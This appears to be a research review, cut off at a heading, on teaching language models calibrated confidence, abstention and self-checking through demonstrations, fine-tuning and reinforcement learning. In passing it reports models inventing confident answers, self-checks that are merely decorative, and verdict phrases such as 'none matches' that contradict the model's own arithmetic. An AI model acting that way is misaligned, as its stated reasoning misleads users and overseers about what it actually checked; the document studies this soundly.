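# Can Language Models Learn Doubt and Self-Checking from Demonstrations?

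## Doubt, self-checking and the ways to teach them

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text before it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces are full of expressions such as "wait", "maybe" and "let me check". Developers want models to have the epistemic habits that such words suggest, meaning regular tendencies to handle their own possible errors well, for instance by stating an appropriate level of confidence, declining to guess, or checking a result. Researchers try to teach these habits by putting examples of careful thinking in a model's prompt, by training the model to reproduce such examples, or by rewarding it for its results. They do not yet know what each method produces, because a model can learn to use the phrases without learning the habits.

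A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination shows the difference. The task is to find the smallest sphere that could hold any one of the rectangular boxes with surface area 54 and volume 23. The sphere must be big enough for the box with the longest diagonal, but suppose two models look for the shortest diagonal instead and get a squared radius of about 8.17. Both then write "wait, let me check". One rechecks its arithmetic, finds no error and gives the wrong answer. The other rereads the question, finds that it minimised where it should have maximised, and gets the correct squared radius, 657/64, or about 10.27.

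The model that fails here is invented, but the other is close to a real case. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, print a trace in which a model working on this same problem interrupts itself with "Wait, wait a second!" and corrects exactly this mistake. They had fine-tuned it on traces containing many expressions of doubt. Without that training, the same model was still repeating one algebraic identity at step 245.

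Even so, Kim and colleagues treat "wait" as a surface sign of something else. They examined moments when four reasoning models voiced doubt although no error had come to light. On average, only 24.4% of those doubts were about reasoning that had actually gone wrong, as judged by GPT-5. They still think this noisy signal is useful, because when an error is hidden, the model has nothing else to react to.

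Words of doubt are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a model may use many of them when it is careful or when it is confused. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) used GPT-5 to extract expressions of uncertainty from the traces of four model families, and "wait" ranked third or fourth in each. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) tracks ten such words as a proxy for behaviour, not as a measure of internal uncertainty. It found more of them in wrong answers than in right ones under both of the training methods it compares.

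Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test directly whether a self-check affects the model's answer. They alter numbers in the steps before the check, leave the check itself correct, and ask the model for its answer. In one of their examples, the model follows the check and recovers the right answer. In another, it ignores the check and the planted error makes its answer wrong. They score each step by how much altering it changes the model's confidence in its original answer, averaged over two cases, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them altered too. They call a step with almost no effect "decorative".

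### Three habits

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. In the paper's experiments, the model states its confidence by picking one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can also look at how likely the model made the tokens of its answer. Users normally see only the text, and they infer confidence from its hedging too. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against substituting one of these signals for another, because token probabilities can match a model's accuracy when its stated confidence does not, or the reverse.

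Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) also includes refusals of harmful requests, but those are a separate matter, since a model may know how to do what it refuses to do. The survey also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that call for abstention, counts both saying "I don't know" and pointing out what is wrong with the question. Answering the question as written without enough of a caveat does not count.

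A model's abstention rate can depend on whether it includes partial abstentions, in which the model abstains but also attempts an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) pushed the internal activations of five models in a direction associated with abstaining. Qwen 3.5 then abstained in 88% of its responses, and the other four models in 94–99%. But 60% of Qwen's responses were partial abstentions. Excluding these lowers its rate to 28%, compared with 83–97% for the other four.

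*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, the systematic checking of intermediate results, from backtracking, which means explicitly dropping an approach when an error turns up. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether checks help by comparing each candidate answer in a model's trace with the next. A corrective check turns a wrong answer into a right one, while a confirmatory check leaves the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Over 90% of the checks examined were confirmatory. A check can also replace one wrong answer with another, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Confirming an answer is a problem only when the answer is wrong, as it was for the invented model above.

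Psychologists divide metacognition, or how people handle their own thinking, into monitoring, which includes judgements such as "I am unsure of this", and control, which means acting on those judgements. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to language models. Stating confidence requires only monitoring. Abstaining and checking also require control, because the model has to do something different when it is in doubt. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. The survey cites work in which models contained usable information about a problem's difficulty but failed to adapt to it.

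### Ways of teaching them

A demonstration is a worked example of the desired behaviour. An in-context demonstration appears in the prompt before the question, and the model tends to imitate it. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same sort of example to change the model's weights. It raises the probability the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. That is, it lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and y the example answer. A "wait" in the answer counts in this sum like any other token, and nothing in the sum depends on whether the model itself was likely to be wrong at that point.

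Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a stronger one, whose knowledge may not match the student's. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a question and an expert's demonstration, and the student only the question. The student writes its own attempt, and at each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method relies on the demonstration improving the model's judgement, as it did in one of the paper's tests. When choosing the correct software tool, the model solved 42% of cases unaided and 100% with the matching demonstrations in its prompt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists worked solutions, failed software tests and feedback on the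 attempt as other forms of extra information.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. The model makes attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on how attempts are scored. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so training favours guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score answers this way. Gandhi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts, which is a reason to show a model demonstrations before using reinforcement learning.

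The phrase "demonstrations rather than training" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean giving examples in the prompt rather than changing the model's weights, or teaching the model by imitation rather than by reward.

| Method | Changes the weights? | What guides the model | Who writes the text it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context demonstration | No | Examples | People or another model |
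| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Examples | Usually people or another model |
| Distillation | Yes | A teacher's outputs | Usually the teacher |
| Self-distillation, as in Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Its own predictions after reading an example | The model itself |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Scores | The model itself |

Supervised fine-tuning counts as training when compared with prompting, and as learning from demonstrations when compared with reinforcement learning. Evidence that it beats prompting therefore does not settle whether reward beats imitation. The line between imitation and reward is also not entirely sharp. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, in its theoretical form, their self-distillation amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x), where c is the demonstration. An attempt y gets a higher reward when the demonstration makes it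 more probable. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, no one checks whether the attempt was right.

### Measuring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives 90% confidence each time, and gets six right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The calculation groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. All ten answers here fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

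The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this example, the score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, if one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one will have the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence ties every time and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

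If the model instead says 60% every time, its calibration error falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. The model is then perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong.

| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
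| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model that reports 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, whereas a score with no discrimination carries no information about which answers are right. A user who learned this model's scale could still act on its scores, which would be impossible if it always reported 60%.

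A model that learned from hedged demonstrations to sound less sure of everything could improve its calibration error and Brier score without getting better at spotting mistakes. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside those two measures.

AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. Some researchers prefer measures from psychology that adjust for this. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which one such measure ranked models in exactly the opposite order to AUROC. AUROC comparisons are safest between models of similar accuracy.

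Evaluations should measure abstention and self-checking separately. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test of only unanswerable questions, so a test of abstention must include answerable ones too. For self-checking, evaluations should count how many wrong answers the checks correct and how many right answers they make wrong.

### Three tests of a result

A good AUROC does not quite show that a model's doubt tracks its own errors, since the model could get a good score by recognising questions that most models find hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. When one answered yes and the other no, the one that answered yes did hardly any better, and even that small advantage vanished after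 they allowed for some models being stronger overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was difficult and differed in how readily they answered yes. Mathematics looked like an exception, but there the reasoning models were trying to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. Moran and Whiting discount this result because they are interested in self-knowledge that does not depend on an attempt, but an attempt is a good way to get a reliable warning if that is all someone wants.

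Self-checking learned on one task may not carry over to others. For example, a model may learn to say "let me check" in arithmetic but never do so when answering a legal question. Gandhi and colleagues taught verification and backtracking with examples from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and they warn that such narrow examples may limit how well the reasoning generalises. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found early evidence, from a single study, that models assess themselves better in some subjects than in others.

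An example of doubt in the prompt can work only while it is there. A change to the model's weights lasts beyond the conversation, but later training can undo it. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one model on three tasks in turn, its performance on each task dropped once training moved on to the next. Its performance held up when they used self-distillation instead. They tested task skills, such as answering chemistry questions, and a habit of doubt could be more or less resistant to later training.

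## Theory: what an example of doubt can and cannot convey

How much doubt a model should express depends on the model's knowledge, but a demonstration shows how much doubt its writer had. A model that imitates the demonstration faithfully copies the writer's doubt and certainty, so it will express doubt in the wrong places if its knowledge differs from the writer's. This mismatch is the main theoretical reason to think that demonstrations are better at teaching a model how to phrase doubt than when to express it.

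### The mismatch argument

Suppose an expert goes through 100 questions, answers the 80 she knows and writes "I don't know" for the other 20. By imitating her, a model learns to answer the same 80 questions and decline the same 20. But it can correctly answer only 45 of the 80, and it could have correctly answered 5 of the 20 it declines.

| | Expert answers (80 questions) | Expert declines (20 questions) |
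|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer (50) | 45 right answers | 5 needless abstentions |
| Model does not know it (50) | 35 guesses | 15 fitting abstentions |

The model should decline 50 questions but declines only 20. If all its guesses are wrong, 44% of its answers are wrong, and more practice at imitating the expert cannot help because the imitation is already perfect. Its abstentions are still slightly informative because some questions are hard for both the model and the expert. The model lacks the answer to 75% of the questions it declines, compared with 44% of those it attempts. Treating an answer as high confidence and an abstention as low confidence gives an AUROC of 0.60, slightly better than chance. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that much of the apparent self-knowledge in models is shared difficulty of this sort.

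Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) generalizes the argument. Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate an expert's demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning. In Gao's example, a person with more common-sense knowledge than the model rarely needs to ask questions, so the model learns to ask just as rarely and has to fill the gap itself. If h stands for what the person knew and the model cannot see, the model's probability for a piece of text x is P(x) = Σ P(x | h)P(h), summed over every possible h. Sampling text from this distribution amounts to guessing an h and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. For each of the 35 questions in the example, the model picks a plausible answer and gives it in the expert's confident tone, without marking it as a guess.

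Gao also describes the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than the person collects information it does not need. Even when the two have the same facts, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person will use a calculator too rarely. The same applies to checking, because how often a step should be checked depends on how often the model gets such steps wrong. Gao extends the argument to prompting, reasoning that a prompted model imitates the people who wrote similar text in its training data. If so, in-context demonstrations would have the same flaw.

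A guess of this kind can also mislead the model that made it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the game correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to play without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random. Because every opened box in its data held a prize, it then predicts with certainty that it has won, although the true chance is one half.

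Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had. They propose treating the action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the belief about the prize unchanged, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, where θ is the prize's location. Only what the model observes after opening the box should change that belief. For a language model, the actions are the sentences it writes. If experts mostly write down what they know, a model that learns from their text has reason to trust whatever it has just written, which is a poor starting point for checking it. The delusion disappears when the model has access to everything the expert saw, so here too the cause is a difference in knowledge.

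John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the mismatch argument to chatbots in a talk in April 2023. In one of Schulman's examples, reported by The Decoder, a model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. This trains the model to draw on facts it has learned if it picked up the title from its original training data, but to answer without the necessary information if it did not. The people who write such examples usually cannot tell whether the model has learned the fact. Schulman wanted training data to include expressions of uncertainty, challenges to false premises and admissions of error, because a model can learn to produce them by imitation. On Schulman's account, it needs reinforcement learning to learn when to produce them.

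Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and separates two possible effects of the Solo example. The model may memorise the answer, which is harmless, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg adds that a model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not. These are the 5 needless abstentions in the table above.

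Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that training all of a model's weights adds the missing fact to its knowledge. Goldberg had already allowed for this, and the added fact does not help with questions outside the training data. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models made up fewer facts after supervised fine-tuning than after the reinforcement learning that followed. A third replied that this held only for the largest model. InstructGPT's reward came from people's rankings of answers, which, as The Decoder notes, do not measure how much more correct one answer is than another. The paper is therefore evidence that reward does not fix the problem automatically, but it does not show whether a reward that penalises errors would.

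### Doubt that comes from the learner

The mismatch disappears if the demonstrations reflect the learner's own knowledge. A developer can ask the model the 100 questions, keep its answers to the 50 it gets right, and write "I don't know" as the example answer to the other 50. A model that imitates these examples perfectly will abstain only where it should. Lin and colleagues used this kind of label to teach GPT-3 to state its confidence, basing each label on GPT-3's accuracy on similar questions. The mismatch argument therefore applies to copying someone else's doubt, not to supervised fine-tuning in general.

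Making these labels requires an answer key, as does rewarding right answers. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and by that definition training on these labels already qualifies. The labels also go out of date. If the model learns ten more answers during training, the old labels still train it to decline those questions, whereas a reward scores its current attempts. On new questions, the model has to recognise for itself which ones it would get wrong. Schulman thought models could do this, at least for simple questions. A model with no internal signal that it would be wrong could learn only a crude rule, such as Goldberg's example of never answering questions about people.

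A reward avoids the mismatch only if it penalizes wrong answers. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −1 in the 100-question example, and again assuming that every guess is wrong, the model that imitates the expert gets 45 − 35 = 10 points, one that answers everything gets 50 − 50 = 0, and one that answers exactly what it knows gets 50. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, the model that answers everything would also get 50. The reward can reinforce abstentions only if the model already produces some, so Goldberg suggests starting with demonstrations that teach the model to say "I don't know", then using the reward to teach it when to say so.

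The mismatch remains in self-distillation, even though teacher and student are the same model, because the teacher's extra information reduces its uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* counted an average of 8.8 words of doubt in responses from a model that was given a solution. Without any guidance, the model wrote much longer responses with many more of these words. A student trained on the short, confident responses may lose doubts that it needs, since it won't be given a solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, discusses this problem as an "imitation gap". Learning from a better-informed teacher works when the student can infer the teacher's extra information from its own input.

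*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may teach a student nothing. The task is to write a string of T zeros and ones that are all the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or 1 in 512 for ten digits. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and writes that digit in every place, so it always succeeds. But the student cannot know its own last digit while it is still writing. Averaged over the two possibilities, the teacher's advice is half zero and half one, which matches what the student already does, so training changes nothing. The student only needed to learn to repeat its first digit, but this teacher could not show it that. The case is contrived, but doubt poses a similar problem for a teacher that has seen the solution, because its confidence depends on information the student lacks.

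### The teacher's mistakes and the student's

Even a well-matched trace of self-correction shows a mistake the student model didn't make. During supervised fine-tuning, the student always continues the example's text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. A student may learn to notice a dropped minus sign in its teacher's algebra and still have no practice in catching the mistakes it tends to make itself, such as misreading questions.

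Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models corrected errors from outside but failed to correct the same errors in their own output. This pattern fits the argument, as well as Ortega and colleagues' account of models that take their own statements as evidence, but it does not show that training by imitation is the cause.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports an extreme case of exposure bias. Patel wrote programs that solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned the programs' steps into reasoning traces and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Some of the traces opened with words such as "Bit" or "Group", while the model habitually opened with "I". Given the preceding tokens of such a trace, the model continued it with 92–95% fidelity. When it wrote from scratch, it never opened that way, so it never used the procedure it had learned.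 A model could similarly learn how a teacher's doubts continue, yet never write the kind of passage that leads to them.

One remedy is to have the student write the training text itself. On puzzles about strings of eight bits, Patel collected the model's own attempts, kept those with right answers and trained the model on them. Accuracy rose from 53% to 68% over two rounds. Several sets of hand-written traces had produced only 5–6%, but the rise from 53% is a safer measure of what the model's own traces added, because training on them started from that level. In Shenfeld and colleagues' form of self-distillation, the student also writes the text. This deals with exposure bias, but the imitation gap returns when the teacher has seen the solution.

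### Equal credit for every token

A trace from a strong reasoning model contains both checks that were needed to reach the right answer and a lot of padding, and supervised fine-tuning gives both the same weight. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, use this to explain a weakness in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The teacher tended to reason at greater length on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for similar models that had not been distilled. Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had kept the teacher's long passages because they led to right answers, while the students learned to imitate the padding along with the important steps. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it by varying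 the weighting.

In training, the upward push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and one with probability 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on improbable tokens, whether or not they are useful, so Hu and colleagues are not quite right that filler and crucial steps cause identical updates. Words of doubt tend to be improbable. Kim and colleagues found that "wait" and "alternatively" had low probabilities compared with other tokens, even in the models that learned well from doubtful traces. Fine-tuning should therefore push hard on these words, regardless of what they did for the answer.

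Reinforcement learning also has a credit problem. As Goldberg notes, the score comes only at the end, so in a simple version every token of a successful attempt gets the same credit. Training can still distinguish useful tokens from useless ones over many attempts, if it raises the probability of right attempts and lowers that of wrong ones. If "wait" appears equally often in both, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A check that appears in three of four right attempts and one of four wrong ones becomes more likely overall. Supervised fine-tuning on right traces alone has no wrong attempts for comparison.

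### Verdicts as fixed phrases

A check ends in a verdict, such as "that's correct" or "this can't be right", which should depend on what the check found. But if most checks in the training traces reach the same verdict, a student can predict it without using the evidence. Most of the checks that Kang and colleagues examined were confirmatory, so a student that always approved its own work would give the same verdict as most of them.

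Patel found a related failure in cryptarithms, puzzles in which the solver uses example equations to work out which digit each symbol stands for. Patel's program solves 71% of them by trying assignments and backtracking when one fails. The fine-tuned model solved only 1–7% across eleven ways of writing out the procedure as a trace. To find out why, Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 of its attempts. In the most common type of elimination line, the model lists some products, writes that none matches and drops the candidate. Across 390 such lines, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion followed from it in only 35%. In one line, the model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the required digit, but still wrote "none matches".

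Patel attributes this to the training traces, where the phrase always followed evidence that justified it, so the model could learn the phrase without learning when it applies. The training loss fell almost to zero and did not reveal the problem. The audit supports this explanation less firmly than the 35% suggests. These lines all end in "drop", so the figure measures how often that verdict was unjustified, but not whether the model would have written "drop" regardless of the evidence.

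Patel also fine-tuned the model on the same puzzles with part of the symbol-to-digit key in the prompt. On 42 test puzzles, it solved 5% with half the key and 57% with the whole key, compared with 3% on the original version. Patel concludes that a model can learn from traces to derive an answer forward from the evidence, but not to search for one. However, revealing the key also makes the puzzles much easier, and methods other than fine-tuning on traces did no better on the original version. Reinforcement learning stayed at 4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, solved one puzzle in 20 from a prompt alone. The difficulty may therefore come more from the search itself than from learning by imitation. Patel also ran each training condition only once.

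Checking was easier to learn when the model had little to search through. Patel took the puzzles from a public competition, and the winning team had its model memorise 4,205 equation patterns with their possible solutions. The model could then recall a short list of candidates and test them against the other equations. It scored 92% over all the puzzle types, against 86% for Patel's best model. This suggests that fine-tuning can teach a check when the evidence for it is already in the text. A doubt about whether the whole approach is sound often has no such evidence, so it is more likely to become a fixed phrase.

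### A proof that occasional doubt is enough

Kim and colleagues argue that doubt can rescue a model's reasoning even if it is only occasional, and they offer a proof. Let H be the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured as entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. They assume that as long as H is above some threshold η, every expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ. If the model also expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each such step, their proposition limits the expected number of steps, τ, until H reaches η:

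E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

Here H₀ is the uncertainty at the start. At each step, doubt occurs with probability at least ρ and removes at least δ, so the average step removes at least ρδ, and all the steps together remove at least ρδ × E[τ] on average. The model cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with, so the expected number of steps, E[τ], is at most H₀/(ρδ). This limit does not depend on any visible error turning up, so it covers the hidden errors for which Kim and colleagues value doubt.

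The formula contains a slip. Kim and colleagues take the total removed to be at most E[H₀] − η, but the last step can bring H well below η. If H₀ = 1, η = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the model needs one step, but the formula gives a limit of 0.2. The proof supports the looser limit E[H₀]/(ρδ), which is 2 steps in this case. The conclusion that rare doubt is eventually enough still holds. With 3 bits of uncertainty at the start, doubt at one step in twenty and half a bit removed each time, the limit is 120 steps.

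A more serious problem is that the proof assumes no step ever raises the entropy H. Low entropy means the model has settled on an answer, which may be the wrong one. A model that gives a wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and useful doubt would have to raise the entropy before it could fall again. The invented model that minimised the sphere in the earlier example could well be in this position.

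The assumption about δ also presupposes that the doubt is informative, which is the point in dispute. Kim and colleagues call it "Epistemic Informativeness". If a model writes "wait" out of habit, δ is 0 and the proposition does not apply. Something like this appears in their own measurements on one competition problem, where they estimated how much information the model's internal state at each token carried about the right answer. The estimate tended to rise where the model evaluated its work, as in "Wait, let me check", but not at a bare "Hmm". Kim and colleagues do not count that "Hmm" as a genuine expression of uncertainty. But if only informative expressions count, the assumption is close to true by definition, and if every "hmm" counts, their example is evidence against it. Support for the assumption therefore has to come from experiments, such as their training runs in which 800 traces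 were enough to instil or suppress words of doubt.

The proposition weakens the mismatch argument as it applies to self-checking. A needless recheck of a sound step uses some extra tokens, so a student that checks when its teacher would, or even at random, may still catch mistakes, provided it really does recheck. Abstaining at random is useless because it discards right answers as readily as wrong ones. Timing also matters more for checking once a model can use tools. Kim and colleagues point out that a contradictory result from a tool can expose an error without any expression of doubt. The remaining role of doubt is to prompt the model to consult the tool, and as with Gao's calculator, the right time to do that depends on what the model can do unaided.

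## Experiments that change only the text a model reads

If examples of careful thinking convey only wording, they should change how a model sounds but not how well its confidence tracks its errors. Researchers can test this without changing the model's weights, by adding examples to a prompt or by inserting, deleting or forbidding words of doubt in the model's reasoning trace. Any change in behaviour then comes from the text.

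### Slow thinking in the prompt

Yoon and colleagues took three reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and put them in the prompts of three models that do not normally reason at length. The traces dealt with trivia questions and showed what the researchers call slow thinking, in which a model considers alternative answers, checks them and sometimes drops one. The three models then answered new questions and stated their confidence. The new questions came from two sets, TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions like those in the examples, and NonambigQA, which contains questions that people had typed into Google.

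| Model and questions | Accuracy, without → with traces | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B, TriviaQA | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B, TriviaQA | 72.8% → 70.8% | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, NonambigQA | 51.1% → 48.1% | 0.309 → 0.269 | 0.658 → 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B, NonambigQA | 59.6% → 62.2% | 0.338 → 0.126 | 0.573 → 0.715 |
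| EXAONE-3.5-32B, NonambigQA | 51.9% → 50.0% | 0.326 → 0.279 | 0.670 → 0.759 |

Calibration error fell and AUROC rose in all six cases, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The models' confidence became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. This is evidence that demonstrations convey more than wording, because merely sounding less sure of every answer would not have raised AUROC.

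The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The "without" figures match those that Yoon and colleagues give elsewhere for a two-turn format, in which the model answers first and then assesses its confidence in a second turn. The models usually did better when they did both in one turn. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.084 in the one-turn format, and the traces reduced it by 0.055 from there, compared with 0.121 from the two-turn figure. For Qwen2.5 on NonambigQA, AUROC fell from 0.720 in one turn without traces to 0.696 with them. The other five gains in AUROC and all six reductions in calibration error remain when measured against the one-turn format, though most of them are modest.

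The design also does not separate the effect of slow thinking from the effect of writing more text. A model that has just read three long traces will probably write more before it answers, which gives it more chances to recall relevant facts or to notice that it can recall none. Isolating the effect of slow thinking would require a comparison with three traces of equal length that go straight to the answer. Yoon and colleagues do not report this comparison, or one with three short, ordinary examples, which would show how much the models gained from seeing examples of any kind.

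Other results from Yoon and colleagues suggest that length alone is not enough to improve calibration. They cut traces off at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. Reasoning models' stated confidence generally became more accurate as their traces went on. Ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had reasoned at all. Yoon and colleagues also made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces, but this did not reliably improve calibration. These results make length an unlikely explanation for the gains in the table, but they don't rule it out because the tests used other models or other prompts.

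### Deleting doubt from finished traces

To find out which parts of slow thinking matter, Yoon and colleagues edited traces written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They removed one feature at a time, gave the shortened trace back to the model and asked again for its answer and confidence. They cut the closing passage on confidence themselves and used GPT-4.1 for the other edits. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 72–73% after each type of edit, so the edits mainly affected confidence.

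| What the model reads before answering (TriviaQA) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original trace | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| The trace without its closing assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| The trace without words of doubt | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| The trace without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

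Without words of doubt, the model became overconfident but better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The same happened on NonambigQA, where calibration error rose from 0.195 to 0.262 and AUROC from 0.749 to 0.784. On TriviaQA, the model gave almost every answer either 95% or 65% confidence, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not. The words of doubt had apparently reduced the model's overconfidence by lowering its confidence overall, without helping it tell which answers were less likely to be right.

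Using fewer levels does not in itself raise AUROC, although Yoon and colleagues think that using only two gave the model an unfair advantage. If a model's levels are in the right order, merging two of them turns some correctly ranked pairs into ties, which count for half, so AUROC falls. A rise suggests that the words of doubt had been shifting the model's confidence in ways largely unrelated to whether it was right.

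The editing itself may also have raised AUROC. In one printed example, the model wrote that it did not recall any orders named Elephant from Sweden or Norway. GPT-4.1 changed this to "there are no orders named Elephant from those countries", turning a remark about memory into a statement of fact. If GPT-4.1 made such changes more often when the resulting statement was true, some of its own knowledge would have leaked into the traces.

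Removing alternatives and backtracking made all three measures worse, and the same example suggests why. The question is which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the original trace, the model considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark. The edited trace mentions only Denmark and its royal family. This edit does no harm when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong, it would delete the rival candidates that should have made the model less confident.

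The two edits overlap, because Yoon and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to remove words of doubt from the straightened traces as well, so it is fairer to compare the two edited versions with each other. Once the words of doubt are gone, removing the alternatives too raises calibration error from 0.109 to 0.161 and lowers AUROC from 0.837 to 0.734. The straightened version is also shorter, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing alternatives. The test also leaves out the most common word of doubt, "Wait," which GPT-4.1 was told to keep because Yoon and colleagues regarded it as a sign of re-evaluation rather than uncertainty.

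This suggests that a doubtful trace in a demonstration is useful more for the rival answer it considers than for the "maybe" in front of it. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tests how a model reads its own trace, not whether a model will come up with useful rival answers after reading examples in which another model did so.

### When examples do harm

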